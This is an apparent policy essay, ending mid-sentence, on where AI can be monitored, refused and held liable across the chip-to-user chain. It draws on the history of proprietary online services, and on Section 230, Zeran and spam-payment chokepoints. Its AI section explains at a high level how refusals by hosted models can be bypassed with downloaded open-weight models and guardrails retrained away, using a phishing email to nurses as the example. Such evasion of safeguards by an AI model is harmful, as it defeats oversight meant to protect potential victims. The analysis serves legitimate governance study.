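# Closed or open AI markets, and where AI can be monitored, restricted and held liable

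## Hosted models, downloadable models, agent protocols and the places where each can be controlled

Companies distribute large AI models in two main ways. A hosted model, also called a closed model, stays on its provider's machines, and customers reach it through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests and receive answers. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude are hosted models. The developer of an open-weight model lets other people download its weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's involvement. Meta's Llama and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are open-weight models.

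A growing set of open protocols surrounds both hosted and downloadable models. An open protocol is a published set of rules for exchanging data that anyone may implement without permission; email and the web depend on them. The newest AI protocols serve agents, which are systems that take actions over many steps, such as calling tools or making purchases. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other.

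In the 1990s, proprietary dial-up services such as CompuServe, Prodigy and America Online, whose owners ran the connection, the software and the content, lost out to an internet built on open protocols. This changed where online conduct could be monitored or stopped. AI raises the same questions about which mix of closed and open the market is likely to settle on, and where in that mix anyone could monitor what people do with AI, restrict it, or hold somebody responsible for the harm.

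### The chain from chip to user

Between a piece of silicon and a finished answer stand a number of businesses, each with its own view of what is going on.

| Layer | What happens there |
|---|---|
| Chips | Firms such as Nvidia and Google design processors for AI, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. |
| Cloud | Companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computers in data centres that hold those chips. |
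| Model developer | A company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek trains the model and decides whether to publish its weights. |
| Weight-hosting site | A site such as Hugging Face stores published weights and hands out copies. |
| Inference provider | A company runs a trained model (running a model is "inference") and sells the output. |
| Application | A chat app, coding tool or customer-service bot collects the user's request, adds instructions and data, and passes it to a model. |
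| Agent protocol | MCP or A2A gives agents, tools and other agents a common format for their messages. |
| Payment | Banks, card networks and payment processors move the money, for the AI service and for whatever an agent buys. |
| User | A person or organisation asks for something and does something with the result. |

A single company can fill several of these roles. Google designs chips, rents them out, trains the Gemini models and puts them into its own apps. In other cases, more companies are involved than it appears. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, gives the example of a large model that powers a translation service, which a cloud company then bundles into a broader product. The firm that trained the model may have no dealings with the person reading the translation and may know nothing about them.

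A chokepoint is a place in this chain where a few actors handle most of the activity and can see it or refuse it. Some layers are certainly concentrated enough to qualify. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) describes a hardware market in which Nvidia and Google dominate chip design, TSMC dominates manufacturing, and the Dutch company ASML supplies the essential lithography equipment. Three companies control roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud computing, according to the Brookings commentary *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026). The commentary uses "chokepoint" in a different sense, to mean a threat to competition, because whoever controls data, computing power or models can decide which rivals get to exist. For oversight, the same concentration is useful, because a rule is easier to enforce on three firms than on three million. The two aims conflict,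 since a policy that reduces concentration to help competition may also remove a place where AI can be monitored or restricted.

Oversight works at a chokepoint only if the few firms there can also see how AI is being used or stop that use. ASML is about as narrow a point as the supply chain has, but it has no way of knowing what anyone types into a chatbot.

### Open at one layer, closed at the next

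Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma divide an AI system into eight components (computing hardware, data, source code, weights, system prompts, operational controls and records, applications, and human labour) and argue that each can be more or less open independently of the others. They therefore reject classifying a whole system as simply open or closed.

Meta's Llama is open-weight but does not meet the formal definition of open-source AI. That definition, which Foster quotes from the Open Source Initiative, a standards body for software licences, requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. Anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download Llama's weights, but Meta has not published the training data or the training code. The Llama 3.1 licence also requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to negotiate separate permission, and an acceptable-use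 policy prohibits a list of purposes. "Open-weight" is a more modest term than "open-source" and more useful for discussing control, because having the weights lets a person run the model unobserved.

An open protocol can connect closed models without changing who holds their weights. Anthropic developed MCP and then contributed it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation. Anyone may now write software that uses MCP to let an agent read a calendar or query a database, but the agent may well run on Claude, whose weights Anthropic does not release. Nobel and colleagues point out that an open-source application that depends on a hosted model inherits that model's limits, and that an open-weight model that only a few proprietary computing clusters can run is still constrained in practice by whoever owns the clusters. The owner of a hosted model exercises this power through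 the API. Brookings notes that hundreds of applications built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 faced costly migrations when the company changed the model's access points.

This complicates the analogy with the 1990s. If every agent used open protocols, AI could look like the early web from the outside while a few companies still processed nearly every request on their own machines.

### Seeing, refusing and paying

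Oversight involves three separate jobs. Monitoring depends on who can see the conduct, access control on who can refuse or stop it, and liability on whom the law can make pay afterwards. Often no single actor does all three.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, make similar distinctions for cloud companies. Record keeping means keeping information, much of which a cloud company already collects for billing. Verification takes more effort, since the company has to check who a customer is or whether the customer's computing matches what they declared. Enforcement means cutting off or limiting service. They want to keep verification and enforcement distinct because a cloud company can close an account on a tip from the police without having noticed anything itself, and it can report a violation it notices without closing the account. Liability also relies on record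 keeping, since a court has little to work with after an accident if no record ties a computation to a person or company.

The standard account of when the law should put this sort of duty on a third party comes from the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, defined gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers. The main models were accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, carried the framework over to the internet and quotes the four conditions under which Kraakman thought such a duty appropriate:

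1. There is "serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter", so that pursuing the wrongdoer directly does not work.
2. Private incentives to act as a gatekeeper are "missing or inadequate".
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers".
4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

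Kraakman also considered the burdens on innocent people. A filter that blocks every request for a fake password-reset email will also block the security trainer who needs one for a staff exercise. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, thinks Kraakman's framework is still too narrow, because it treats the people whom gatekeepers control mainly as potential wrongdoers and pays little attention to their rights to speech and privacy. The objection is fair and also applies to AI, where the gatekeeper may be reading private conversations. But it does not make the four conditions wrong, since a gatekeeper who fails to meet them imposes those burdens on everyone and achieves little.

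For AI, the condition about market alternatives matters most. An accountant who refuses to certify false accounts stops the fraud only if no other accountant will sign. Similarly, a company that refuses a harmful request to its hosted model stops the user only if the user can't get the same help from another model that is good enough for the job. Whether the condition holds therefore depends on the whole market, and one provider can't ensure it, however diligent it is. Zittrain saw the same problem in file-sharing, where the company Grokster's 2005 loss in the US Supreme Court had no practical effect on the distribution and use of that sort of software.

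The questions of how the AI market is structured and where AI can be controlled are therefore closely linked. Much depends on the capability gap, the time by which the best open-weight model trails the best hosted one on a given measure. If a harmful task needs only the abilities of last year's models, a determined person refused by today's hosted models can go elsewhere. If the task needs the very latest abilities, the gap delays that person for a while. In either case, lazy or unskilled people may give up at the first refusal, so refusals that can be bypassed still have some value, but they are not reliable in Kraakman's sense.

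### One request by three routes

Criminals have used WormGPT, a tool built on the open model GPT-J, to write phishing emails and malware. Someone could use such a tool to write an email that appears to come from a hospital's payroll office and tricks nurses into typing their passwords into a fake page.

A request to a hosted model goes to the provider's machines, where safety filters can examine it before the model processes it, and the provider can see and log the full text of the request and the answer. The provider can refuse the request, either because a filter blocks it or because the model has been trained to decline it, and can close the user's account. If the request came through another company's app, that company can also read and refuse it. A hosted provider can therefore act as all three of Kraakman's types of gatekeeper: whistleblowers, who alert the authorities; bouncers, who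 turn people away on simple grounds; and chaperones, who watch and influence a client through a continuing relationship.

On the second route, the user downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a rented server. The site hosting the weights can detect the download, and it could have declined to offer the model, but it never has access to the email. Hugging Face has relied on licences that restrict how people may use a model, but *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) points out that breaches are hard to verify because the use happens elsewhere.

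The cloud company is closer to the activity, but it sees little beyond billing details and basic data on how its hardware is running. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that a cloud company could probably use such data to recognise very large training or inference jobs, but that it could not identify or block a particular model without looking directly at the customer's code or data. Their proposals concern customers who spend tens of millions of dollars or more, and one person drafting phishing emails on one rented machine spends far less. The cloud company can easily close that person's account, but it relies on a complaint from someone else to identify it.

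Many people who use open-weight models pay an inference provider to run the model instead of renting a server and running it themselves. Their text passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can read it and refuse requests much as OpenAI or Anthropic could. However, a customer whom one provider turns away can take the same request to another provider that offers the identical model.

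In the third route, the user runs the model on their own computer. The weight-hosting site may have a record of the download, but after that nobody else in the chain can see or refuse the request. The developer cannot patch or recall the copy. The model may still be trained to decline such requests, but, as *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) explains, a model on its own cannot control how people prompt it or what they do with the output, and it cannot stop anyone from retraining it to remove its guardrails. The first chance for anyone else to notice comes at the hospital, through its email system or its nurses.

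On the first two routes, payment companies can see that a customer pays an AI provider or a cloud company, and they can decline the transaction, but they can't see the request. In *How to regulate the Net?*, McCullagh (2005) circulated a message from Seth Belzley, who had written an article on internet intermediaries with Ronald Mann and thought that making payment companies liable was likely to be the most effective way to end certain kinds of illegal conduct online. That is plausible for conduct that depends on payments, such as running an illegal shop, but a payment company has no transaction to decline when someone runs a free model on a computer they already own. Who owes compensation on each route depends more on statutes and court rulings than on who could see what.

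### The kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence can settle where AI is heading or where control would work. Closed services gave way to open protocols in the 1990s, but those services sold connections and content, and the economics of training a large model may be quite different. Market data cover what customers use and pay for now, but not where they would go if a provider turned them away. Economic models can be used to project further ahead, as long as their assumptions hold. Providers reporting on their own controls can count only the abuse they caught. Experiments with downloaded models show which safeguards a skilled person can remove, but not how many people will do so. Engineering estimates cover what chips and cloud services could detect, but not whether anyone will build and require the equipment. Protocol specifications set out what software must or may do, though the people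 who implement them make their own choices. Statutes and rulings determine who can be held liable, but a judgment against a company does little about copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

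## The historical case: how proprietary online services lost to the open internet

The consumer online business in the United States began in 1979, when CompuServe, which rented computer time to companies, opened a service called MicroNET for people with home computers. Eight days later a rival called The Source held a launch party at which Isaac Asimov predicted that it would become as vital as electricity and running water. For a decade the business stayed small. CompuServe had 10,000 subscribers in early 1981, according to the history column *This Day in Tech*. *The Determinants of Network Growth* (Wang, Gallaugher and Vasudevan, 1996) puts the total for all services at about 1.5 million in January 1990 and nearly 7 million in April 1995.

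Six services had most of these subscribers. The counts below are a trade newsletter's March 1995 figures, as relayed by Savetz On-Line. Much of the account that follows comes from Wired's *Keyword* (1996), a long profile of America Online (AOL).

| Service | Owner | Subscribers, March 1995 | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompuServe | H&R Block, a tax-preparation firm | 2.7 million | Was losing 10,000 members a day in 1996; AOL later bought it |
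| America Online | Independent | About 2 million | Became the largest internet access provider |
| Prodigy | IBM and Sears | 1.3 million | Its founders gave it up in 1996, after losses of about $1.2 billion |
| Delphi | News Corp. | 140,000 | Turned into a set of web forums |
| GEnie | General Electric | 75,000 | Had 20,000 members left in 1996, after two sales in eight months |
| eWorld | Apple | Not listed | Apple closed it in 1996 |

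In 1995 and early 1996, the industry appeared concentrated and thriving. The same newsletter counted 8.5 million users in July 1995, 95% of them with the six big services. (Wang and colleagues put the six services' share at about 85%, but their data go back to 1990.) By January 1996 the total was 11.3 million, up 79% in a year.

### What the services sold

Members of a proprietary online service dialled into its computers by modem and used its software to reach mail, news, games, shopping, discussion boards and chat rooms. They could not join discussions on other services. Because CompuServe and Prodigy each owned their whole system, they were also obvious targets for lawsuits over what their members posted.

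Proprietary online services mainly sold time online. In 1984 PlayNet, a small service for the Commodore 64, charged $6 a month plus $2 an hour, a third of CompuServe's hourly rate. AOL, which began in 1985 as another Commodore service, still charged $2.95 an hour in 1996. Wired reported that AOL's members spent 40 million hours a month online, a quarter of them in chat. Subscription fees made up 90% of AOL's income, and a third of the customers provided about two-thirds of the revenue. The business therefore depended on a minority of customers who chatted a great deal and ran up large bills.

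The services also bought content. *Time* magazine moved from AOL to CompuServe in 1995 because CompuServe guaranteed it $3.5 million, while AOL had offered $1 million. AOL's Greenhouse programme invested up to $500,000 in a start-up and promised to promote it. In return, AOL typically took 20% of the company and two or three years' rights to its material. AOL also paid the start-up royalties based on how long members spent on its site.

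### The price war and the change of leader

Online services were cutting prices for years before the web became important. GEnie still charged $18 an hour for peak-time use after a cut in April 1989, but in August 1990 it introduced a flat rate of $4.95 a month for off-peak use, and Delphi lowered its rates as well. In April 1993 AOL cut its prices in the same week that Prodigy confirmed an increase for July. In October 1994 both companies cut their rates sharply to win new subscribers.

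Campbell-Kelly, Garcia-Swartz and Layne-Farrar (2008), in *The Evolution of Network Industries*, use network economics to analyse these price wars and the displacement of the leader. A service has network effects when each user gets more out of it as others join. If the effects are strong enough, the market may "tip", meaning that newcomers all choose the biggest service because it is the biggest, and the leader becomes very hard to dislodge. CompuServe lost its lead despite having a ten-year start on AOL.

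Wang and colleagues provide some evidence on why by comparing the market shares of the six services at 14 dates between March 1990 and April 1995. Offering Windows software was associated with a share 15 to 19 percentage points higher. AOL fits this pattern well. It had 180,000 members in September 1992, released a Windows version in 1993, and had 350,000 members that September. Services that had been running longer, or that reviewers found easier to use, also had larger shares. The evidence for network effects was weak. Larger services charged higher joining fees, as one would expect if people pay more to join a bigger network, but their monthly and hourly charges showed no such pattern.

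The study has only 76 observations of six firms and no data on advertising, so it can't reliably separate the effect of Windows software from AOL's other efforts, such as mailing free disks to households across the country. Still, weak network effects would explain how a newcomer that was easier to use could catch up. CompuServe was ahead in March 1995, but AOL reached 4 million members that November and 6 million in 1996.

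All this competition moved people from one closed service to another. The pressure to open up came from the internet.

### Why the open internet won

The first obstacle to be removed was legal. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds basic research, paid for the internet's main network from 1986 and restricted its commercial use. The NSF never enforced the restriction tightly and let a few private networks connect early on, according to *Commercialization of the Internet* (Greenstein, 2001). A 1992 law then officially lifted the restriction, which reassured companies that they could do business over equipment the government had paid for. The government's involvement ended in 1995 (Greenstein, 2011, *Nurturing the Accumulation of Innovations*). Few firms would have invested in selling access without legal permission, though permission alone doesn't explain why customers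 came.

The web gave those customers something to look at. Tim Berners-Lee invented it in 1989 at CERN, a physics laboratory, and Mosaic, a graphical browser from the University of Illinois, made it easy to use. Netscape, which sold a rival browser, went public in August 1995 to enormous publicity. The Nation's *America Online* puts the number of websites at 23,500 in 1995 and over 2 million by 1998. AOL had about 1,100 content sites of its own in 1996, and no company could have matched the web by signing up partners one at a time.

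The browser explains only part of the shift to the open internet, however. Greenstein concludes that if it had arrived a few years later, the internet would still have gone commercial, only more slowly. E-mail was the most popular use throughout the 1990s and would have drawn in households and businesses even without web pages. In Wang and colleagues' data, offering web access made no measurable difference to a service's market share up to April 1995. The test was weak, because web access was available in only 8% of the observations, but it suggests that the web affected the online services mainly after the price war.

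Almost anyone could start a business connecting people to the internet. Universities had been running banks of modems for years, and Greenstein explains that an entrepreneur had to add little more than billing software to turn such an operation into an internet service provider (ISP), a company that sells access. Several hundred customers could pay for the equipment and a fast connection at one location. AT&T launched a national service in 1995 and quickly won a million customers, yet small firms kept entering and the market did not consolidate around well-known companies. By 1998 more than 92% of Americans could reach seven or more ISPs with a short local call.

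American telephone companies usually charged nothing extra for local calls, but they charged by the minute for calls over more than about 30 miles. ISPs therefore set up close to their customers. *Computers and the Internet* (Greenstein, 2000) describes research that mapped over 40,000 of their local access numbers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, also exempted ISPs from the access charges that competing telephone companies had to pay. An ISP could thus use the telephone company's wires to reach every home in town cheaply and without negotiating permission.

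Cable television lines had no such rules. When ISPs asked Time Warner for access to its cable network in 2000, the company wanted 75% of an ISP's subscription revenue and 25% of its revenue from advertising and online sales, according to reports that reached the FCC. It also wanted a $50,000 deposit, the right to set the customer's price, and links to its own content on the top half of the ISP's home page. Time Warner replied that it already dealt with television channels this way. If telephone companies had been free to ask for the same terms, the thousands of small ISPs would probably never have existed.

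Many ISPs charged $19.95 a month or less for unlimited use. At AOL's hourly rate, the same money bought less than seven hours, so the heavy users who supported AOL had the most to gain by leaving. Wired reported that AOL signed up 2.1 million members and lost 1.4 million in the second quarter of 1996. A survey that year found nearly half of connected households using an ISP and 35% using an online service, the reverse of six months earlier. AOL tried offering 20 hours for $19.95. In October, Microsoft relaunched the Microsoft Network (MSN), which had started in 1995 as another closed service, as a web-based service with unlimited internet access for the same price. AOL introduced its own unlimited plan at $19.95 in December.

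AOL's flat price was both a response to the open internet and a cause of its spread. It let millions of inexperienced users browse the web without worrying about hourly charges. Because an extra hour online no longer brought in extra subscription revenue, AOL needed to sell its members' attention to advertisers and shops.

Publishers were the last to be freed from the closed services, where they needed a contract and had to maintain a separate area on each service they joined. The theatre magazine *Playbill* shut its AOL channel in 1997 because keeping up several forums was too much trouble, and built a website that anyone with a browser could use. But a publisher on the web did not necessarily find its audience there. The investment site The Motley Fool was on both AOL and the web in 1996, and two-thirds of its 40,000 daily visitors came through AOL, where its chat rooms and regulars were.

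Greenstein calls the whole process "innovation from the edges". In Digitopoly's *Twenty years of the Commercial Internet*, he describes people with different ideas working in many places, with nobody able to decide for all of them. An ISP in a small town could try something that AT&T thought pointless. The common standards that made this possible came from the coordinated, collective work of committees that maintained the internet's protocols and let anyone use the designs and propose improvements.

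He also insists that the outcome was not inevitable. Established firms resisted and tried to control the competition, and newcomers prevailed because those attempts failed. This account is more useful than the claim that open systems naturally beat closed ones, because it recognizes that incumbents who are better at resisting could win.

### AOL opened its walls and kept growing

AOL's greatest years came after it opened to the internet, contrary to the usual story that it was a walled garden killed by the web. The History of the Web recounts that AOL added older internet tools for finding documents in 1994, a web browser in 1995 and Microsoft's Internet Explorer in 1996. Members could therefore reach almost anything on the internet by the time AOL introduced the flat price, which also preceded its greatest years.

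By the end of the decade AOL had about 40% of the American access market, while EarthLink and MSN each had well below 10%. Greenstein puts AOL's share higher, at close to half of households. According to InternetNews' *FCC Gives AOL Time Warner A-OK*, AOL had nearly 29 million subscribers worldwide in January 2001, including 2.6 million who came with CompuServe. GEnie and eWorld collapsed as the web took off, so opening up did not guarantee survival. AOL had more members, software that beginners could manage, and a vast marketing budget.

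Greenstein observed that AOL's customers infrequently used the internet access it provided, because the company worked to make its own content the main attraction. As its audience grew, AOL could increasingly charge publishers for prominent placement, whereas a few years earlier it had been offering them guarantees. Disney complained to the FCC in 2000 that AOL made publishers who bought space disable links to outside websites, and capped the share of visitors they could send elsewhere. The FCC did not establish whether this was true. But a company could evidently have a lot of influence over what people saw without locking them in, just by being the page where they started.

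AOL declined as broadband spread. Its business relied on telephone lines that it could use on regulated terms, but high-speed access ran largely over lines owned by companies that sold internet service themselves. By 2004, 39% of American internet users had broadband at home. Many of AOL's advertisers had also gone out of business in the dot-com crash. AOL ended its dial-up service in September 2025.

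### Instant messaging stayed closed

AOL's instant messaging stayed closed. This kind of service let people see which friends were online and exchange short messages with them in real time. Each provider kept a database of its users' names and whether they were connected, and users could talk only to people in the same database. AOL owned the two leading services, AOL Instant Messenger (AIM) and ICQ. Anyone on the internet could join AIM for free, but AOL blocked rival services from exchanging messages with its members. AOL cited security, according to Computerworld's *Competitors say instant messaging decision little help*.

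Network effects were much stronger in messaging than they had been among the online services, since a messaging program is useless to someone whose friends all use another one. When AOL and Time Warner asked to merge, the FCC worried that AOL's hold on text messaging, combined with Time Warner's cables and films, would let the company dominate video messaging too. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, made the merged company open its cables to at least three outside ISPs, starting with EarthLink. In January 2001 the FCC approved the merger with a condition on messaging.

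The condition left ordinary text messaging alone. It barred AOL Time Warner from offering new streaming-video features in its messaging over its own broadband lines until it did one of three things:

1. It could adopt a standard from a recognised body that let its servers exchange messages with other companies' servers.
2. It could sign a contract to do so with one significant competitor, and with two more within 180 days.
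3. It could show that circumstances had changed so much that the condition no longer served the public interest.

A coalition of rivals doubted that this would do much good. AOL eventually used the third option for having the condition lifted. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2003) lifted it that August, after AOL presented figures showing that its share of messaging had fallen from 100% in June 1999 to 61.5% in December 2000 and 58.5% in February 2003. Microsoft and Yahoo each had about a fifth of the market. The FCC reasoned that if the market were tipping, the largest firm should be gaining users as the market grew, but AOL was losing them.

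The telephone company BellSouth objected that many people used several messaging programs because AOL would not connect to the others, and that this inflated the numbers for AOL's rivals. The FCC took the use of several programs as a sign that AOL had not locked anyone in. Both readings are reasonable, and the market-share data can't show which is right. Two FCC commissioners dissented, arguing that AOL's share had only "eroded slightly". The chairman, who had opposed the condition from the start, wrote in the *Statement of Chairman Michael K. Powell* (2003) that events had confirmed his analysis.

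Most of AOL's loss of share came before the condition existed, so the condition can't have caused it. The condition also didn't get the networks connected. By 2003 three messaging services were competing, but each was still closed, even though all three ran on the internet's open protocols.

### Minitel and i-mode

In France and Japan, centrally run services lasted much longer. The French state telephone administration, later France Télécom, launched Minitel nationally in 1982 and ran it until June 2012. It gave out small terminals for free in place of printed directories. By the mid-1990s there were about 6.5 million terminals and some 25,000 services, including train bookings, banking, news and many chat lines.

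France Télécom ran the network and the billing, while publishers ran their services on their own computers. From 1984 users paid by the minute on their telephone bill, and the company passed part of the money to the publisher. A small publisher needed the telephone company's approval, but it didn't have to negotiate a guarantee as *Time* did, or persuade strangers to give it a credit card number. The web had no equally easy way to charge for content, so French publishers had good reason to stay on Minitel.

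NTT Docomo, Japan's largest mobile operator, launched i-mode in February 1999 and had about 20 million subscribers two years later. Docomo chose which sites appeared on its phones' official menu and collected their fees through the phone bill for a commission of about 9%. Users could also type in the address of any unofficial site, and web developers could build one easily because i-mode used a simplified form of HTML. According to a magazine article that the FCC cited in its merger review, Japan Airlines was selling 20,000 tickets a month through Japanese web phones. Customers could reach the timetable in two clicks, while Americans needed seven just to find a flight number.

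With both Minitel and Docomo's service, one company controlled the network, the billing and, to a large extent, the device. Small ISPs could not offer users another means of access, so they could not undermine these systems as they had undermined CompuServe. Both systems were also fairly generous to publishers and less closed than AOL had been in 1993, which is probably part of the reason they lasted.

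Minitel and i-mode eventually lost to new devices. Home computers brought the web to France, and smartphones brought the full web and app stores to Japan, where Docomo stopped taking new i-mode customers in 2019 and scheduled the service to close in March 2026. But both services lasted roughly thirty years, so a regulator in Paris in 1995 would have been wrong to assume that central control was about to vanish.

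### Reasoning from one case

The American causes arose within about five years of each other and strengthened one another. Cheap local calls made small ISPs viable, the ISPs' flat prices drew in users, and the users gave publishers a reason to build websites. We can't observe what would have happened in the 1990s with metered local calls or without the 1992 law, so Greenstein's well-informed judgement about a late browser can't be tested directly. Comparisons with France and Japan help only a little, because those countries differed from the United States in several ways at once.

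A single case can still refute a general claim. Six firms with 95% of the users could not keep their market closed, so high concentration doesn't prove that a closed market will last. An open network doesn't guarantee that power will be dispersed either, since AOL's best years came after it gave its members access to the open internet. But we can't tell from one case how often either outcome occurs, or how likely either is for AI.

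This history should also make anyone cautious about forecasts made while a market is changing. In 1992 most observers expected the internet to have trouble adapting to commercial use. In 1995 nearly everyone expected Microsoft's closed network to dominate the market, but within months Microsoft was turning it into a gateway to the internet. In 1996 much of Wall Street thought AOL was finished.

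## The historical record: who policed the open internet

In 1991 and 1995, New York judges ruled on two libel suits against proprietary online services over what other people had written. Together, the rulings made it risky for a service to supervise its members at all.

### Cubby and Stratton Oakmont

In *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc.* (1991), Cubby, a small company, sued CompuServe in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York over Rumorville, a daily newsletter about broadcast journalism that CompuServe carried. Rumorville had called Cubby's competing product, Skuttlebut, a "new start-up scam". Rumorville's publisher had no contract with CompuServe. It supplied the newsletter to an outside firm that ran CompuServe's Journalism Forum, one of more than 150 forums on the service. CompuServe couldn't review issues before they appeared, and said it had received no complaints.

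American libel law treats newsstands and libraries as distributors, which are liable only if they knew or had reason to know of a defamatory statement. The court put CompuServe in the same category and dismissed the claims without a trial. Godwin, a lawyer for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, welcomed the decision as a possible model for other courts, though it did not bind them.

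Prodigy, by contrast, advertised itself as a family service and compared itself to a newspaper. Its software screened every message for offensive language, and its contracted "Board Leaders" could delete messages that broke its guidelines. In October 1994 an unidentified user of its Money Talk board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont and its president, Daniel Porush, of criminal fraud. The firm sued Prodigy, which replied that nobody could check 60,000 messages a day by hand.

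In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, Justice Ain (1995) held that Prodigy had become a publisher by choosing to edit. A publisher is liable for a libel as if it had written the words itself, whether or not it knew about them. The ruling was preliminary, and MediaLawLetter (1995) reported that it opened the way to a trial on whether the statements were false and whether Prodigy had taken sufficient care. There was no trial because Stratton Oakmont dropped the suit after Prodigy apologised, according to the Digital Media Law Project. Porush, Stratton's president, pleaded guilty to securities fraud in 1999.

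A service that removed some bad messages now faced more legal risk than one that ignored them all. Ain had anticipated the objection and thought the market would pay a service for the extra risk. That was optimistic, since families' fees would have had to cover a possible libel suit over any of those 60,000 daily messages.

### Section 230 and Zeran

Congress reversed the Prodigy ruling, *Stratton Oakmont*, less than nine months later. Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden proposed what became Section 230 of the Communications Act. The official report on the final bill, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), listed overruling *Stratton Oakmont* as one of the section's specific purposes.

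Section 230, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code, gives online services two main protections. Courts may not treat a service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. A service is also not liable for removing, in good faith, material that it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". The person who wrote the material remains liable, and so does a service that helped to develop it, as Cox (2020) later explained. The distinction between hosting material and helping to develop it matters again when software writes the text. Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law, and in 2018 Congress added an exception for some sex-trafficking cases.

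The text did not mention distributors, so a service could arguably still be liable, as a newsstand would be, if someone told it about a libel and it did nothing.

Kenneth Zeran made that argument. In April 1995, six days after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, somebody posted an advertisement on AOL for T-shirts with jokes about the attack and told buyers to call "Ken" at Zeran's number in Seattle. Zeran had nothing to do with it, but he couldn't change the number because he used it to run his business from home. AOL promised to remove the message, but more appeared over the following days, and by the end of the month Zeran was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. After a radio announcer in Oklahoma City read the message on air, police watched Zeran's house to protect him.

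Zeran lost because Chief Judge Wilkinson (1997), in *Kenneth M. Zeran v. America Online, Incorporated*, held that a distributor is one kind of publisher, so Section 230 protected AOL even after Zeran's calls. He also argued that liability on notice would work badly in practice. A service would risk a lawsuit by keeping a message but not by deleting it, so it would tend to delete whatever anyone complained about. People could then silence critics simply by complaining. Services would also have a reason not to look for offensive material, because looking would give them notice of more possible libels.

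FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* criticised the court for finding a broad free-speech aim in a law that Congress wrote to encourage screening. The criticism has some merit, because a service with complete immunity has no legal reason to screen anything. Most federal appeals courts nonetheless adopted Wilkinson's reading, but the Congressional Research Service notes that some recent decisions may signal a retreat from it.

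Wilkinson had no data to support his prediction of how services would behave. He also wrote that the original culprit would not escape accountability, but nobody ever identified the person who had posted the messages. Zeran blamed AOL for keeping poor records of its users. AOL could delete the messages, but the law did not require it to do so, or to keep the records that might have led Zeran to somebody he could sue.

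### Copyright and removal on notice

Section 230 does not affect intellectual property law, so record companies and film studios could still sue online services over what their users copied. In 1998 Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, whose "safe harbour" exempts services that meet certain conditions from paying damages for their users' infringements.

For a service that stores users' material, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

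1. The copyright owner sends a notice identifying the work and the infringing copy.
2. The service removes the copy promptly and tells the user.
3. The user may send a counter-notice saying that the removal was a mistake.
4. The service puts the material back after 10 to 14 business days, unless the copyright owner has gone to court.

The service must also close the accounts of repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. It has no general duty to monitor its users, but it loses the safe harbour if it knows about infringing material and leaves it up. Companies that only carry traffic face lighter conditions, while search engines must remove links when notified.

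Under US law, then, a service could ignore a complaint about libel but had good reason to act on one about copyright infringement. The copyright system was close to what Zeran had wanted, and later research on it provided a rough test of Wilkinson's prediction.

### CompuServe's manager in Munich

Neither American law helped Felix Somm, who managed CompuServe's German subsidiary. CompuServe's customers could read Usenet, a collection of discussion groups that nobody owned and that thousands of computers copied from one to another. In late 1995 Bavarian investigators told CompuServe that some of the groups contained illegal pornography, and the company blocked more than 200 of them. It could not block them in Germany alone, so it blocked them for customers everywhere. It restored most of them in February 1996 and offered parents filtering software instead.

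Prosecutors still took Somm to trial. In May 1998 a Munich court gave him a two-year suspended sentence, even though the prosecutors had by then joined the defence in asking for an acquittal. His subsidiary only connected German customers to computers in Ohio, and he had no practical way to control what was on them. An appeal court acquitted him in November 1999.

Bavarian authorities could not act against Usenet itself, but they could put pressure on a CompuServe manager who lived in Bavaria. For two months, that pressure gave one German state some control over what Americans could read through CompuServe. It did little to restrict the pornography, because the newsgroups remained on other computers and Germans could still read them through other internet providers. As a gatekeeper, CompuServe did not meet Kraakman's third condition, because its customers could switch providers.

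### Following spam to the bank

By 2010 a crime could pass through half a dozen countries without depending on any single company that an outsider could easily identify. *Click Trajectories*, a 2011 study by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, traced one example. On 27 October 2010 a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, sent an email advertising Viagra. The link led to a domain name registered in Russia. A computer in China translated the name into an address, a computer in Brazil displayed the shop, and a payment page on a machine in Turkey took the order. A bank in Azerbaijan collected the money, and ten days later a package arrived from Chennai in India.

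The researchers wanted to find the narrowest point in chains like this. From August to October 2010 they collected nearly a billion links from seven outside feeds of spam and from botnet software they ran themselves. Their programs visited enough websites to cover 98% of the links. They concentrated on shops selling medicines, replica luxury goods and pirated software, and matched these shops to 45 sales programmes, which supplied the goods and paid spammers a commission.

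To find out which banks handled the money, the team then attempted 120 purchases, each with a new prepaid Visa card. The card issuer supplied records that identified the seller's bank. Of the 120 purchases, 76 were authorised and 56 went through. Only 13 banks handled the 76 authorised purchases, and three of them, in Azerbaijan, St Kitts and Latvia, served the programmes responsible for more than 95% of the spam for these goods.

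That famous 95% measures the volume of spam. A programme that sent few emails but made many sales would barely affect it. Nor was the concentration unique to banks. What set the banks apart was how hard they were to replace, as Levchenko and colleagues' figures show:

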